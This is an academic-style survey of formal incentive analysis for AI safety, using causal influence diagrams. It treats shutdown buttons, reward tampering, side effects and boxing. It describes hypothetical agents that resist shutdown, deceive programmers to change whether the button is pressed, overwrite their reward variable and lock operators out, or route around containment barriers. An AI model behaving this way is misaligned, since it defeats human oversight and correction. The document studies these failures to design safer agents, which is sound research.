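# Formal incentive frameworks for corrigibility, reward tampering and containment in AI

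## Five safety problems and the question of incentives

Incentive analysis is a part of AI safety research. It uses a description of a decision problem to work out what an AI system would gain by influencing or responding to particular parts of the world, such as its off-switch, the program that computes its reward, or a network connection that its operators have closed. Researchers at DeepMind, the Australian National University and the University of Oxford developed much of it from 2018 onwards. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of a decision problem whose arrows represent causation and information. Most of the results are theorems about the best policy an agent could follow. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems come close to such a policy.

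### Agents, rewards and optimal policies

An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to score well on some measure. The textbook setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent also receives a reward, a number that depends on the state. In chess, the state is the board position, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

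A policy, written π, is a rule that says what the agent does given what it observes. To compare policies one needs a score for a whole course of events, and that score is the utility, U. For a reinforcement learner, a system that learns from reward by trial and error, U is normally the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted. The value of a policy is its expected utility:

V(π) = E[U | π]

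This is the probability-weighted average of U over everything that might happen under π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average, and there can be several optimal policies.

An agent has an incentive to influence or respond to something if an optimal policy would gain by doing so. For example, an agent has an incentive to block its off-switch if blocking it raises the agent's expected utility. This does not imply that the agent has feelings or conscious desires, or even that the utility exists anywhere in the machine. As Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a system whose training is over runs a fixed policy and receives no further reward, yet it still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. They treat such a system as an agent because doing so predicts its behaviour, but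 they concede that this approach offers little insight into systems with limited reasoning power or inputs that an attacker has designed to cause errors.

### The five problems

If a robot's only goal is to win chess games, being turned off stops it from playing more, so by its own measure any action that lets this happen scores very badly. Omohundro used this case in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from the year before. It illustrates the problem of off-switch integrity, which means that the shutdown button works and that the agent obeys it, without blocking it or manipulating anyone into pressing it. Corrigibility is the wider disposition to accept shutdown and correction without resistance or manipulation. Carey (2024) reviews the early work in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that a utility maximiser may ignore a shutdown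 instruction or manipulate whether it comes, and Orseau and Armstrong found in 2016 that some reinforcement learning algorithms tend to follow such instructions while others do not. Carey adds that an agent can also fail by shutting down on command but leaving copies of itself running.

Reward gaming means scoring well on a badly specified reward without interfering with the process that computes it. In the video game CoastRunners, the designers wanted an agent to win a boat race, but it steered in a small circle, repeatedly collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats. The game counted the points correctly. Clark and Amodei described the case in 2016. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) also describes an agent in the game RoadRunner that preferred to die at the end of the first level to avoid the harder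 second one. Both cases really happened, while most of the other examples in the paper's catalogue were hypothetical when it was written. Researchers therefore noticed reward gaming largely through training runs that had gone wrong, whereas they came to the shutdown problem through thought experiments and small models.

Utility function corruption is any unintended change to an agent's goal, whether the agent or something outside it makes the change. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist talks it into the goal of burning them, after which it works against everything it used to pursue. The change can also be accidental. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a system that improves its own code and alters its reward function in a subtle but bad way. Reward tampering is easy to confuse with this, but it is interference with the process that produces the reward.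 In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an automated system administrator discovers that one variable in the computer's memory tracks its reward perfectly. The program sets the variable to an enormous value and encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower it again. Its goal is still a high reward, as it always was. The older term "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s on rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre. Schmidhuber, Orseau and Ring, and Hibbard studied the question between 2007 and 2012 as part of the theory of agents that can modify themselves.

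A side effect is a change to the world that the agent causes but does not need for its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, repeat an example of a highly capable system directed to cure cancer, which fills the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. The damage to the biosphere is a side effect because the system does not need it to find the cure. In the same example the system kidnaps people as test subjects, which is not a side effect under this definition because it is a means to the cure. One early response was to limit how hard a system optimises. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace that idea to Herbert Simon's 1956 proposal that an agent should accept any plan above a certain threshold. They doubt that this would be safe, because the system could clear the threshold by building a powerful helper that does maximise.

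Finally, boxing means confining an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through approved channels. Omohundro considered a system whose designers try to stop it from rewriting itself by putting operating-system barriers between it and its own code. He argued that if a rewrite would serve the system's goals, it will treat the barriers as problems to solve. It might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or run an interpreter on top of the protected code and change the interpreter instead. Other researchers tried to make confinement easier by designing an "oracle", a system that only answers questions and has no other means of acting on the world.

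### Why such different goals might lead to the same behaviour

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with some other goal. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is the usual starting point for the idea that very different agents would share some instrumental goals. He called these drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

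Omohundro's argument starts from self-modification. The changes a system makes to its own software affect everything it does afterwards, whether they improve its efficiency or damage its goals, so it has reason to state its goals explicitly before it changes anything. Omohundro held that these goals will take the form of a utility function, because an agent whose preferences fit no utility function wastes resources. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and paying for petrol. Several drives follow from explicit goals. The agent protects its utility function, because a future version with a different one would pursue something else. It protects itself, because it achieves nothing when it is off. It also acquires space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal, and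 it does so with no particular regard for who loses them.

Omohundro himself noted exceptions to the claim that agents will protect their goals. For example, an agent may gain by visibly adding a taste for revenge to its utility function if this deters an opponent. A larger gap in the argument is that an agent won't necessarily do what would help it. The argument requires a system that can predict how its actions affect its own future, which an ordinary chess program can't do because it represents only board positions, not its power cable. Others rejected the conclusion even for very capable systems. Waser and Hall thought such systems would find cooperation and trade more useful than force, and Tipler thought resources are so plentiful that the systems would leave people alone.

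Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model for checking claims like Tipler's. The model's universe has separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent picks an action for each region, and the resources it assigns there determine which actions are available. Its utility is a sum of terms, one for each region, and each term depends on how its region ends up. The agent is indifferent to a region if the term for it is constant. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that may need resources to start but uses none of them up and yields at least one more. The intended example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it.

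Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan extracts resources from region i. This result is weak because other optimal plans may leave the region alone. For the stronger theorem, let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without resources from region i. If those resources would let it get more than u from the other regions, every optimal plan extracts them. This can be true even if the agent cares about region i. If the agent's utility differs by at most Δ between the region's best and worst states, every optimal plan still extracts the resources whenever they let the agent get more than u + Δ from the other regions.

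In a toy example called the "Bit Universe", every region is a row of cells, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can permanently burn a cell to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a cell. Its goal is to maximize the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more than others. If one region has a weight of zero and the other regions start with enough 0s in total, every optimal plan burns the whole unweighted region, except perhaps a single cell. If two cells were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. If the region has a positive weight instead, the agent sets its cells to 1 or burns them, again with at most one exception. Neither outcome would be likely to suit people who lived in that region and had their own views about its cells.

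The model adds conditions to Omohundro's argument. Anyone who thinks a powerful agent would ignore humanity now has to argue either that the agent values the human region as it stands, or that taking the region's resources would use up more than it gained. Pointing out that there is more energy in space is not enough. But the theorems are about acquiring resources and the harm this does, and they add little to Omohundro's argument about shutdown and the protection of goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that can find the best plan however hard the search, and they place it outside the world it acts on, so they can represent its death or its loss of computing power only crudely. In 2024 Carey wrote that there was still no formal definition of a convergent instrumental goal, the later term for the kind of shared goal Omohundro described.

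### From a checklist to influence diagrams

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter instead drew the agent and its surroundings as a causal graph, with a node for each thing the agent's actions might change, and asked a short list of questions about each node. For a function, such as the rule that computes reward, they asked whether the designers could have misspecified it and whether the agent or anything else could modify it. For a signal or a state, they asked whether it could mislead and whether anything could alter it improperly. The boat race and the system administrator thus appeared at neighbouring nodes of the same graph. An analyst could use the list to find what might go wrong at each node, but still had to argue separately that the agent stood to gain from it, because the graph did not mark the agent's decisions or its goal.

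Decision analysts had used influence diagrams since at least the 1980s to help people choose well. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them to predict what an agent would do, asking which nodes it has an incentive to observe and which it has an incentive to control. They proved that, for a single decision, the graph alone is enough to determine whether either incentive is possible. That same year, Everitt and Hutter replaced their 2018 report with a new one on reward tampering, now written in terms of influence diagrams.

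### The claim, and how strong it is

When the graph includes decisions and utilities, each of the five problems can be stated as a question about which variables an optimal policy benefits from influencing or must respond to.

| Problem | Variable at issue | Question about optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch integrity | The shutdown instruction | Do they all respond to it, and do they gain by influencing whether it comes? |
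| Reward gaming | Whatever the reward rule scores | Do they gain by influencing something the designers did not mean to reward? |
| Utility function corruption | The stored goal | Do they gain by changing it, or by guarding it? |
| Side effects | Parts of the world that the goal leaves out | Do they influence these at all, even with nothing to gain? |
| Boxing | Parts of the world beyond the approved channels | Do they gain by influencing these, and does a route exist? |

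Side effects fit the wording badly, because the agent gains nothing from a by-product. Carey gives them a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers influence whether or not the agent gains from it. Accidental corruption of the goal also fits badly, since the only question about the policy is whether it guards against the accident.

In its weakest form, the claim offers a shared notation for describing all five problems. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues promise "a common language for incentive analysis" and list work that had already used it, including work on reward tampering and on whether people can redirect an agent. A shared notation is useful if it shows differences that were hard to see before. For example, the 2019 survey by Everitt, Kumar and colleagues diagrams two proposals for learning what a user wants. The proposals look much alike in prose,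 but the diagrams show that the user's preferences determine the reward directly in one and only through feedback data in the other.

A shared method of diagnosis is a bolder claim, since it means that the same inspection of the diagram finds the fault in every case. The method works well for a system that predicts share prices. If the system forecasts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, and the company fails because traders believe the forecast, the forecast is correct and earns full reward. The diagram shows the problem as a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The method has worked less well in other cases. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) contains a diagram that fits an agent equally well with or without an added safety layer, so nobody could use it to tell which agent is safer. *Counterfactual Planning in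 AGI Systems* (2021) describes similar trouble with indifference methods, which aim to leave an agent with nothing to gain from preventing or causing its own shutdown. Drawing these methods as influence diagrams proved much harder than expected, although the paper does include diagrams that clearly show how three safety mechanisms fit together in one agent.

In its boldest version, the claim is that one kind of repair works for all five problems. The share-price predictor offers a possible example. If the designers reward the system for accuracy in a hypothetical world where nobody reads its answer, they remove the path from answer to reward through the actual world, and with it the reason to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Everitt and colleagues expected this type of repair to help with incentive problems in many other contexts. That does not follow from the vocabulary or the diagnosis,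 as the off-switch shows. Cutting paths can remove an agent's reason to interfere with the button, but the agent must also obey the button, which requires its decision to depend on it.

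## How incentives are defined in a causal influence diagram

Obeying an off-switch and leaving it alone are separate requirements, so the analysis needs more than one kind of incentive. Everitt and colleagues define one for responding to a variable and another for controlling it. Both definitions involve what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, so they need a causal model that can be used to work this out.

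### From a causal model to a decision problem

A structural causal model contains endogenous variables, which the analyst wants to explain, and exogenous variables, which represent the factors outside the model that affect them. Each endogenous variable has its own exogenous variable. A function determines the endogenous variable's value from that exogenous variable and from its direct causes, called its parents. All the randomness comes from a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. In a graph of the model, an arrow runs from each parent to the variable it affects, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable.

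An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from learning that X equals x. In an example from Carey, a garden sprinkler is on half of the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. Somebody who sees healthy grass should be 90% confident that the sprinkler is on, but somebody who transplants healthy grass into the garden should stay at 50%, because grass has no effect on sprinklers. A soft intervention replaces the function for X with another function of the same inputs.

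Some questions cannot be answered even from the results of every possible intervention, as a variation on the sprinkler example shows. Suppose that 90% of lawns need watering and the other 10% thrive only when dry. Alternatively, suppose that 80% need watering, 10% thrive either way and 10% never thrive. In both cases, anyone who experiments with sprinklers will find that 90% of watered lawns are healthy and 10% of dry ones are. But of the lawns that are healthy with water, none would have been healthy without it in the first case, while one in nine would have been in the second. This difference is counterfactual, and it can be determined only from the functions in the structural model. W(x) denotes the value that a variable W would have taken after do(X = x), with all the exogenous variables unchanged.

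A causal influence diagram represents variables as three types of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, represent what the agent is trying to maximise, and no arrows leave them. All other nodes are structure nodes. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before it decides. All other arrows represent causation.

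The main safety example in the paper by Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts to a user of a website. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The system observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and both affect the clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests but don't want the system to win clicks by changing the user's opinions.

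A structural causal influence model adds probabilities to this diagram, along with a function for every variable except the decision. The policy is the missing function, which takes the observed variables, plus a private source of randomness if the agent randomises, and returns a decision. Adding a policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meanings. The analyst can then calculate the expected utility of every policy, identify the optimal ones, and work out what an intervention would change. Dawid proposed this kind of model in 2002 under the name "functional influence diagram".

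The next four definitions assume a single decision. They can still apply to a Markov decision process if choosing a whole policy counts as one decision.

### Value of information and response incentives

The value of information of a variable is what the agent would gain by observing it before deciding. If V* is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach, the value of information of X is:

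V*(with X observed) − V*(without X observed)

A variable's value of information is how much more reward the agent can expect if it observes the variable than if it doesn't, with its other observations unchanged. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. It can expect 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the coin's value of information is 0.5. The definition applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, since the agent can't observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

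One can often tell from the graph alone that a variable has no value of information, by using d-separation. This is a rule for working out whether one variable can carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. It considers every path between the two variables, including paths that run against the arrows. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, knowing B blocks the path. In a collider A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless one knows B or something downstream of B. For example, suppose a light comes on if two fair coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help in guessing the other, but someone who has also seen whether the light is on can work out the other coin. Two variables are d-separated if what the agent knows blocks every path between them, and they are then independent, given that knowledge, in every model with that graph.

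To test whether a graph allows X to have value of information, one adds an information link from X to the decision D. The answer is no if

X ⊥ U | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from", U is the set of utility nodes downstream of D, and Pa(D) is the set of everything the agent observes, now including X. In words, X is useless if it carries no further information about the utility once the agent knows its own decision and its other observations. An observation that meets this condition is "nonrequisite".

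Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this imaginary cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects their education, and education affects the grade. The utility is the prediction's accuracy. Gender is nonrequisite because both paths from it to accuracy are blocked. One runs through the prediction, which is the agent's own decision. The other runs through the prediction and back to the high school, which the agent also observes. The high school is requisite because it carries information about the grade through education.

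An agent's decision can also depend on variables that it never observes, as long as they affect something it does observe. This is the idea behind the response incentive. Let D(ε) be the decision that a policy produces when the exogenous variables have the values ε, and let D(x, ε) be the decision it produces with the same ε after do(X = x). The policy responds to X if, for some x and some ε,

D(x, ε) ≠ D(ε)

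There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. Deleting all the nonrequisite information links from a graph leaves its "minimal reduction". The graph allows a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D, meaning a path that follows the arrows.

In the grades example, race has such a path through the high school, so a response incentive on race is possible. Yet race has no value of information, because a system that knows the school would learn nothing more about the grade from race. If the university hides the school from the system, race becomes useful to know, but the system has no way to respond to it. Value of information is therefore a poor guide to what an agent's decision depends on. Designers want an admissions system not to respond to race, but they do want an agent to respond to a shutdown instruction.

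A response incentive does not guarantee obedience. The definition requires only that some change in X alters the decision in some circumstances, so a machine that did the opposite of every instruction would also meet it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, acknowledge that the graph gives only a yes-or-no answer and cannot show whether the response is appropriate. They also point out that the intervention on X comes after the agent has chosen its policy, so the agent cannot adapt its policy to the intervention.

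### Value of control, and why it was not enough

The value of control of a variable is what the agent would gain if it could set that variable, whether or not it is able to. Formally, X has positive value of control if

max over π of E[U | π] < max over π and g of E[U(g) | π]

where g is a soft intervention on X, that is, a new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. An agent that has to guess an unseen coin could expect 0.5 more if it could also arrange for the coin always to land heads, so the coin's value of control is 0.5.

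Soft interventions are needed because some variables are worth controlling only for the information they carry. In the post by Everitt and colleagues, Mr Jones reads the weather forecast and then decides whether to turn on his sprinkler. He would gain by controlling the weather. He would also gain by controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate, but fixing it at "sunny" every day would not help him.

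The graph allows positive value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. For example, Mr Jones also sees whether his newspaper has arrived. The only path from the newspaper to the grass goes through his decision and relies on an information link he can ignore, so he would gain nothing by controlling the newspaper.

In their 2019 paper on influence diagrams, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". This term overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour, because it included variables the agent could not influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. The term "observation incentive",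 for a positive value of information, had the same flaw, since a pilot would have an observation incentive on the plane's altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. In the recommender diagram, every node except the decision can have positive value of control, including the opinions the user held before the system showed any posts.

Carey and colleagues replaced these terms with the response incentive and a "control incentive", which the 2021 paper renamed the instrumental control incentive. The new definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let d be some decision other than the one the agent actually makes. X(d) is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d, and U(X(d)) is the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The effect of switching to d thus reaches the utility only by way of X. There is an instrumental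 control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there are some observations c that the agent might make and some alternative decision d such that

E[U(X(d)) | π*, c] ≠ E[U | π*, c]

One way to picture this is to give the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the agent's choice for the first copy affects its utility.

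Under the graphical criterion, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if X lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node or is the utility node at the end of that path. In the recommender diagram, only the clicks and the user's later opinions meet this condition. The original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts. A variable that the decision influences but that has no effect on the utility doesn't meet it either, and the impact incentive covers that case.

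### The recommender in numbers

Suppose that the recommender has only two options, polarising posts and neutral posts. Polarising posts make the user's opinion extreme, and neutral posts leave it mild. The number of clicks depends on both the posts and the opinion:

| | Extreme opinion | Mild opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising posts | 8 | 5 |
| Neutral posts | 6 | 4 |

Only two of these outcomes can happen. Polarising posts lead to an extreme opinion and 8 clicks, and neutral posts lead to a mild opinion and 4 clicks. The optimal policy is to show polarising posts.

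To check for an instrumental control incentive on opinion, we keep the polarising posts but give the user the opinion that neutral posts would have left. That opinion is mild, so the system gets 5 clicks instead of 8, which means there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Of the 4 clicks that the system gains by choosing polarising posts over neutral ones, 3 come from the effect on opinion and 1 comes from the posts themselves. Carey warns that, in general, no experiment can measure a quantity like this without further assumptions, because it combines two courses of events that can't both occur.

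The same table shows how the instrumental control incentive differs from value of control. In this model, the value of control of the user's opinion is zero, because a system that could set the opinion directly would make it extreme and earn 8 clicks, the same number it already earns. The incentive is still present, so a model can have an instrumental control incentive without positive value of control. Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive as a refinement of value of control to the variables that an agent can influence. Their description holds for the graphical criteria, because any graph that allows the incentive also allows positive value of control, but it doesn't hold within every model.

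The definition also doesn't require the influence to benefit the agent, although the name suggests an agent that is trying to bring about the change it causes. Suppose the 8 and the 5 are swapped, so that polarising posts earn 5 clicks with an extreme opinion and would earn 8 with a mild one. Polarising posts are still the best choice, since neutral posts earn only 4, and there is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion because 8 is not equal to 5. But the change in opinion now reduces the system's clicks by 3.

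Carey compares the incentive with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intent, which is stricter. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if some worse policy would be at least as good once the effect on that variable was guaranteed. With the original table, the recommender does not intend to influence opinion in this sense, because polarising posts would earn 8 clicks and neutral posts only 6 even if the user's opinion were certain to be extreme. It would intend the influence if neutral posts earned at least 8 clicks from a user with extreme opinions, because the only advantage of polarising posts would then be their effect on opinion. Intent and instrumental control incentives nevertheless have the same graphical criterion, so it is impossible to distinguish them from a diagram alone.

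### What a diagram can rule out

A graphical criterion is sound if every incentive it rules out is absent from all models with that graph. It is complete if every incentive it fails to rule out is present in at least one model with that graph. Everitt and colleagues proved that all four criteria are sound and complete for graphs with a single decision.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. To prove soundness, suppose there is no such path. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not change X. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not change the utility. Either way, U(X(d)) equals U, so there is no incentive. To prove completeness, suppose such a path exists. Let the agent choose 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path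 copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under a choice of 0 lowers the utility to 0, so the incentive is present in this model.

Completeness was harder to prove for value of information. If X is not d-separated from the utility, the two are statistically dependent in some models, but X might affect only the spread of the utility and not its average, in which case knowing X would be useless. The proof therefore has to construct a decision problem in which the agent does worse without X. If the path from X to the utility has no colliders, the agent can simply guess a coin flip. X shows how the coin landed, and the agent earns 1 for a correct guess. If there are colliders, the problem uses several coins, and the agent learns which pairs match but needs X to work out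 the coin that determines its payoff. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues found that the 1999 criterion, taken literally, would class the high school in the grades example as useless information. Two other groups proved the result independently in 2020.

A diagram alone cannot prove that an incentive is present, because an arrow shows only that one variable may affect another, not by how much or under what conditions. If the 5 in the table of clicks were an 8, polarising posts would earn 8 clicks whatever the user's opinion. Opinion would still affect clicks when the posts are neutral, so the diagram would stay the same. But the system shows polarising posts, for which opinion would no longer matter, so the incentive would be gone.

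Variables that aren't d-separated in a graph are statistically dependent in almost all models with that graph. Carey suggested that a similar argument might show that an incentive is present in almost all models whose graph allows it, but as of June 2024 nobody had established this. The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

When the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on X, no policy can affect the utility through X. Ruling out a response incentive is a weaker result, because it shows only that at least one optimal policy ignores X. The grade predictor has an optimal policy that ignores gender, but it may have others that use gender to break ties between equally good predictions, and training could produce one of those. Carey and colleagues also warn that if two variables tend to move together, an incentive to control one can lead to much the same behaviour as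 an incentive to control the other. Removing the incentive to control a user's opinions is therefore of little practical use if the system still has an incentive to control something that changes along with them.

### Several decisions

Most agents act more than once, and the incentives at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with two dials that opens only when both are set to 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock will stay shut whatever it does next, so it has no such incentive.

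Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive at a given decision. The incentive may be present under every policy for the other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy. Each version implies those after it. The incentive on the second dial is present under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

The single-decision criteria remain sound in this setting when applied to one decision at a time, with all the others treated as chance events. If a criterion then rules out a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive, none of the four versions of that incentive can be present, because the agent's rule for any other decision is one of the functions that the corresponding chance event could have had. The criteria are complete only for the weakest version, which requires a single policy of any kind.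 For the stronger versions, a criterion may fail to rule out an incentive that a better criterion would exclude.

Another approach is to treat the agent's entire policy as a single decision, but then the analyst can't tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to. Neither approach works reliably with several agents, because the others may change their behaviour when the environment changes. Everitt and colleagues mention actor-critic systems, in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is its score, and the state of the world is not on the path from its action to that score. By the single-agent definition, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state, yet it behaves as if it were steering the state towards higher reward, because the critic's scores predict the reward.

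Researchers have made the most progress on value of information, where the difficulty is handling agents that forget. An agent has perfect recall if it remembers all its earlier observations and decisions each time it makes a decision. A "soluble" graph meets a weaker condition, under which the agent may forget only what is no longer relevant to its remaining decisions. Carey reports that van Merwijk and colleagues found a complete criterion for soluble graphs in 2022. The criterion covers observations of chance events, but not an agent's observations of its own earlier decisions.

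Incentives are harder to determine in insoluble graphs. Suppose that an agent sees a fair coin and makes a first decision. It then makes a second decision, when it can see its first decision but not the coin. It earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The best plan is to copy the coin in the first decision and then copy the first decision in the second, which earns 1 every time. If the agent couldn't see its first decision when making the second, it could expect only 0.5. The first decision is therefore "material" to the second, meaning that the agent does worse if it can't observe it. Yet none of the existing criteria could settle whether this graph allowed the first decision to be material. Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 criterion, the strongest available for insoluble graphs, could not rule it out, and nobody had shown in general that such cases were possible.

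In chapter 5 of the thesis, written with Lee and Evans, Carey proves that for a large class of graphs every observation is material in some model. The graph has to meet three conditions:

- Every decision has a directed path to the outcome.
- No observation is d-separated from the outcome by the decision it informs and that decision's other observations.
- For each decision and each of its observations, the agent's choice of rule at that decision is not d-separated from the outcome by all the decisions and all the other observations, together with any decisions that these determine.

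No sound criterion could rule out materiality in these graphs, so failing to do so is not a flaw in Lee and Bareinboim's criterion. But this shows only that one of the criterion's requirements is necessary. As of June 2024, it was still an open question whether the criterion as a whole was complete.

An agent that makes several decisions can use earlier ones to pass information to later ones, which makes it harder to prove that an observation is material. The proof requires a model in which the agent does worse without the observation, so the agent must not be able to recover the same information from another source. In one of Carey's graphs, adding a little noise to the other source is enough to prevent full recovery. The best expected utility is 10.99 with the observation and 10.95 without it. Carey then adds two more decisions that are meant to pass a value along to the outcome. The agent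 can now mix the missing information into the values it passes along and separate it out at the final decision. It earns the maximum of 11 without the observation, so the proof no longer works.

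## The off-switch: obeying a button without controlling it

Off-switch integrity requires that the agent have an incentive to respond to the shutdown instruction (a response incentive) but no incentive to influence whether it is given (an instrumental control incentive). Both requirements are difficult to meet at once because an agent whose utility depends on the instruction has a reason to respond to it, but may have an equally good reason to prevent or cause it.

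### What a shutdown button should achieve

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four things that a corrigible agent does. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

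Soares and colleagues argued against trying to produce this behaviour by adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for deceptions that the penalty's definition had missed. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also doubted that uncertainty about its goal would make an agent corrigible. If programmers directed a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they were dissatisfied, it would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

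To make the problem smaller, Soares and colleagues considered an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function with five properties:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
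5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

In the model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. If they have not pressed it, the agent receives the utility of its normal task. If they have, it receives utility c for shutting down and less for carrying on. This makes the agent obey the button, but the agent's first action depends on the size of c.

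For example, suppose the agent's ordinary plan yields 10 units of utility if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. The agent can also give up 1 unit to deceive the programmers into feeling reassured or alarmed.

| Plan | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Reassure the programmers | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
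| Alarm the programmers | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent reassures them if c is below 7.75 and alarms them if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that such thresholds exist for any manipulative action that carries a utility penalty for the agent and changes the chance of a press. Setting c too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could do harm to get somebody else to press it. Goldstein and Robinson nevertheless propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They argue that such systems would avoid some dangerous instrumental goals and that their proposal can overcome the worry about manipulation.

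If c is 10, the most the agent could earn without a press, no plan is worth more than the ordinary one, so the agent no longer gains by reassuring or alarming anyone.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's method of utility indifference generalises this repair by calculating the compensation for each plan separately. Let N be the utility of the normal task and S the utility that rewards shutting down. In the version that Carey analyses, an agent that receives the shutdown instruction gets S plus a payment of

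E[N | no instruction] − E[S | instruction]

If p is the probability of the instruction, the agent's expected utility is

(1 − p) E[N | no instruction] + p (E[S | instruction] + E[N | no instruction] − E[S | instruction])

which simplifies to E[N | no instruction]. Since p has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by making the instruction more or less likely in itself. In the example, the ordinary plan is worth 10 and either kind of deception is worth 9. The agent still shuts down on command, because by then its earlier actions have fixed the size of the payment and only S depends on what it does next.

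The formula also shows the method's flaw, which is that the agent plans as if the instruction will never come until it does. Such an agent has no reason to maintain equipment that it would need only for shutting down, or to make sure that the programmers know enough to give the right instruction. It also has no reason to avoid building helpers that would carry on without it, so the method fails the fourth requirement. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a separate approach called "ignorance", which builds agents to behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen, and credits Armstrong with showing that the two approaches are equivalent in a certain sense.

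Using a conditional expectation creates another difficulty. Suppose an investment system earns 10 if the market rises and 0 if it falls, with equal probability, and the chance of a shutdown instruction is independent of the market. Its expected utility under the method is 5. Suppose it can then pay 1 to arrange for the programmers to press the button if and only if the market falls. The absence of an instruction now implies that the market rose, so the system's expected utility becomes 9. The system gains by controlling when the instruction comes, even though the market is no more likely to rise.

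Taylor's "causal indifference" (2016) avoids this by using interventions. The agent maximises

E[N | do(no instruction)] + E[S | do(instruction)]

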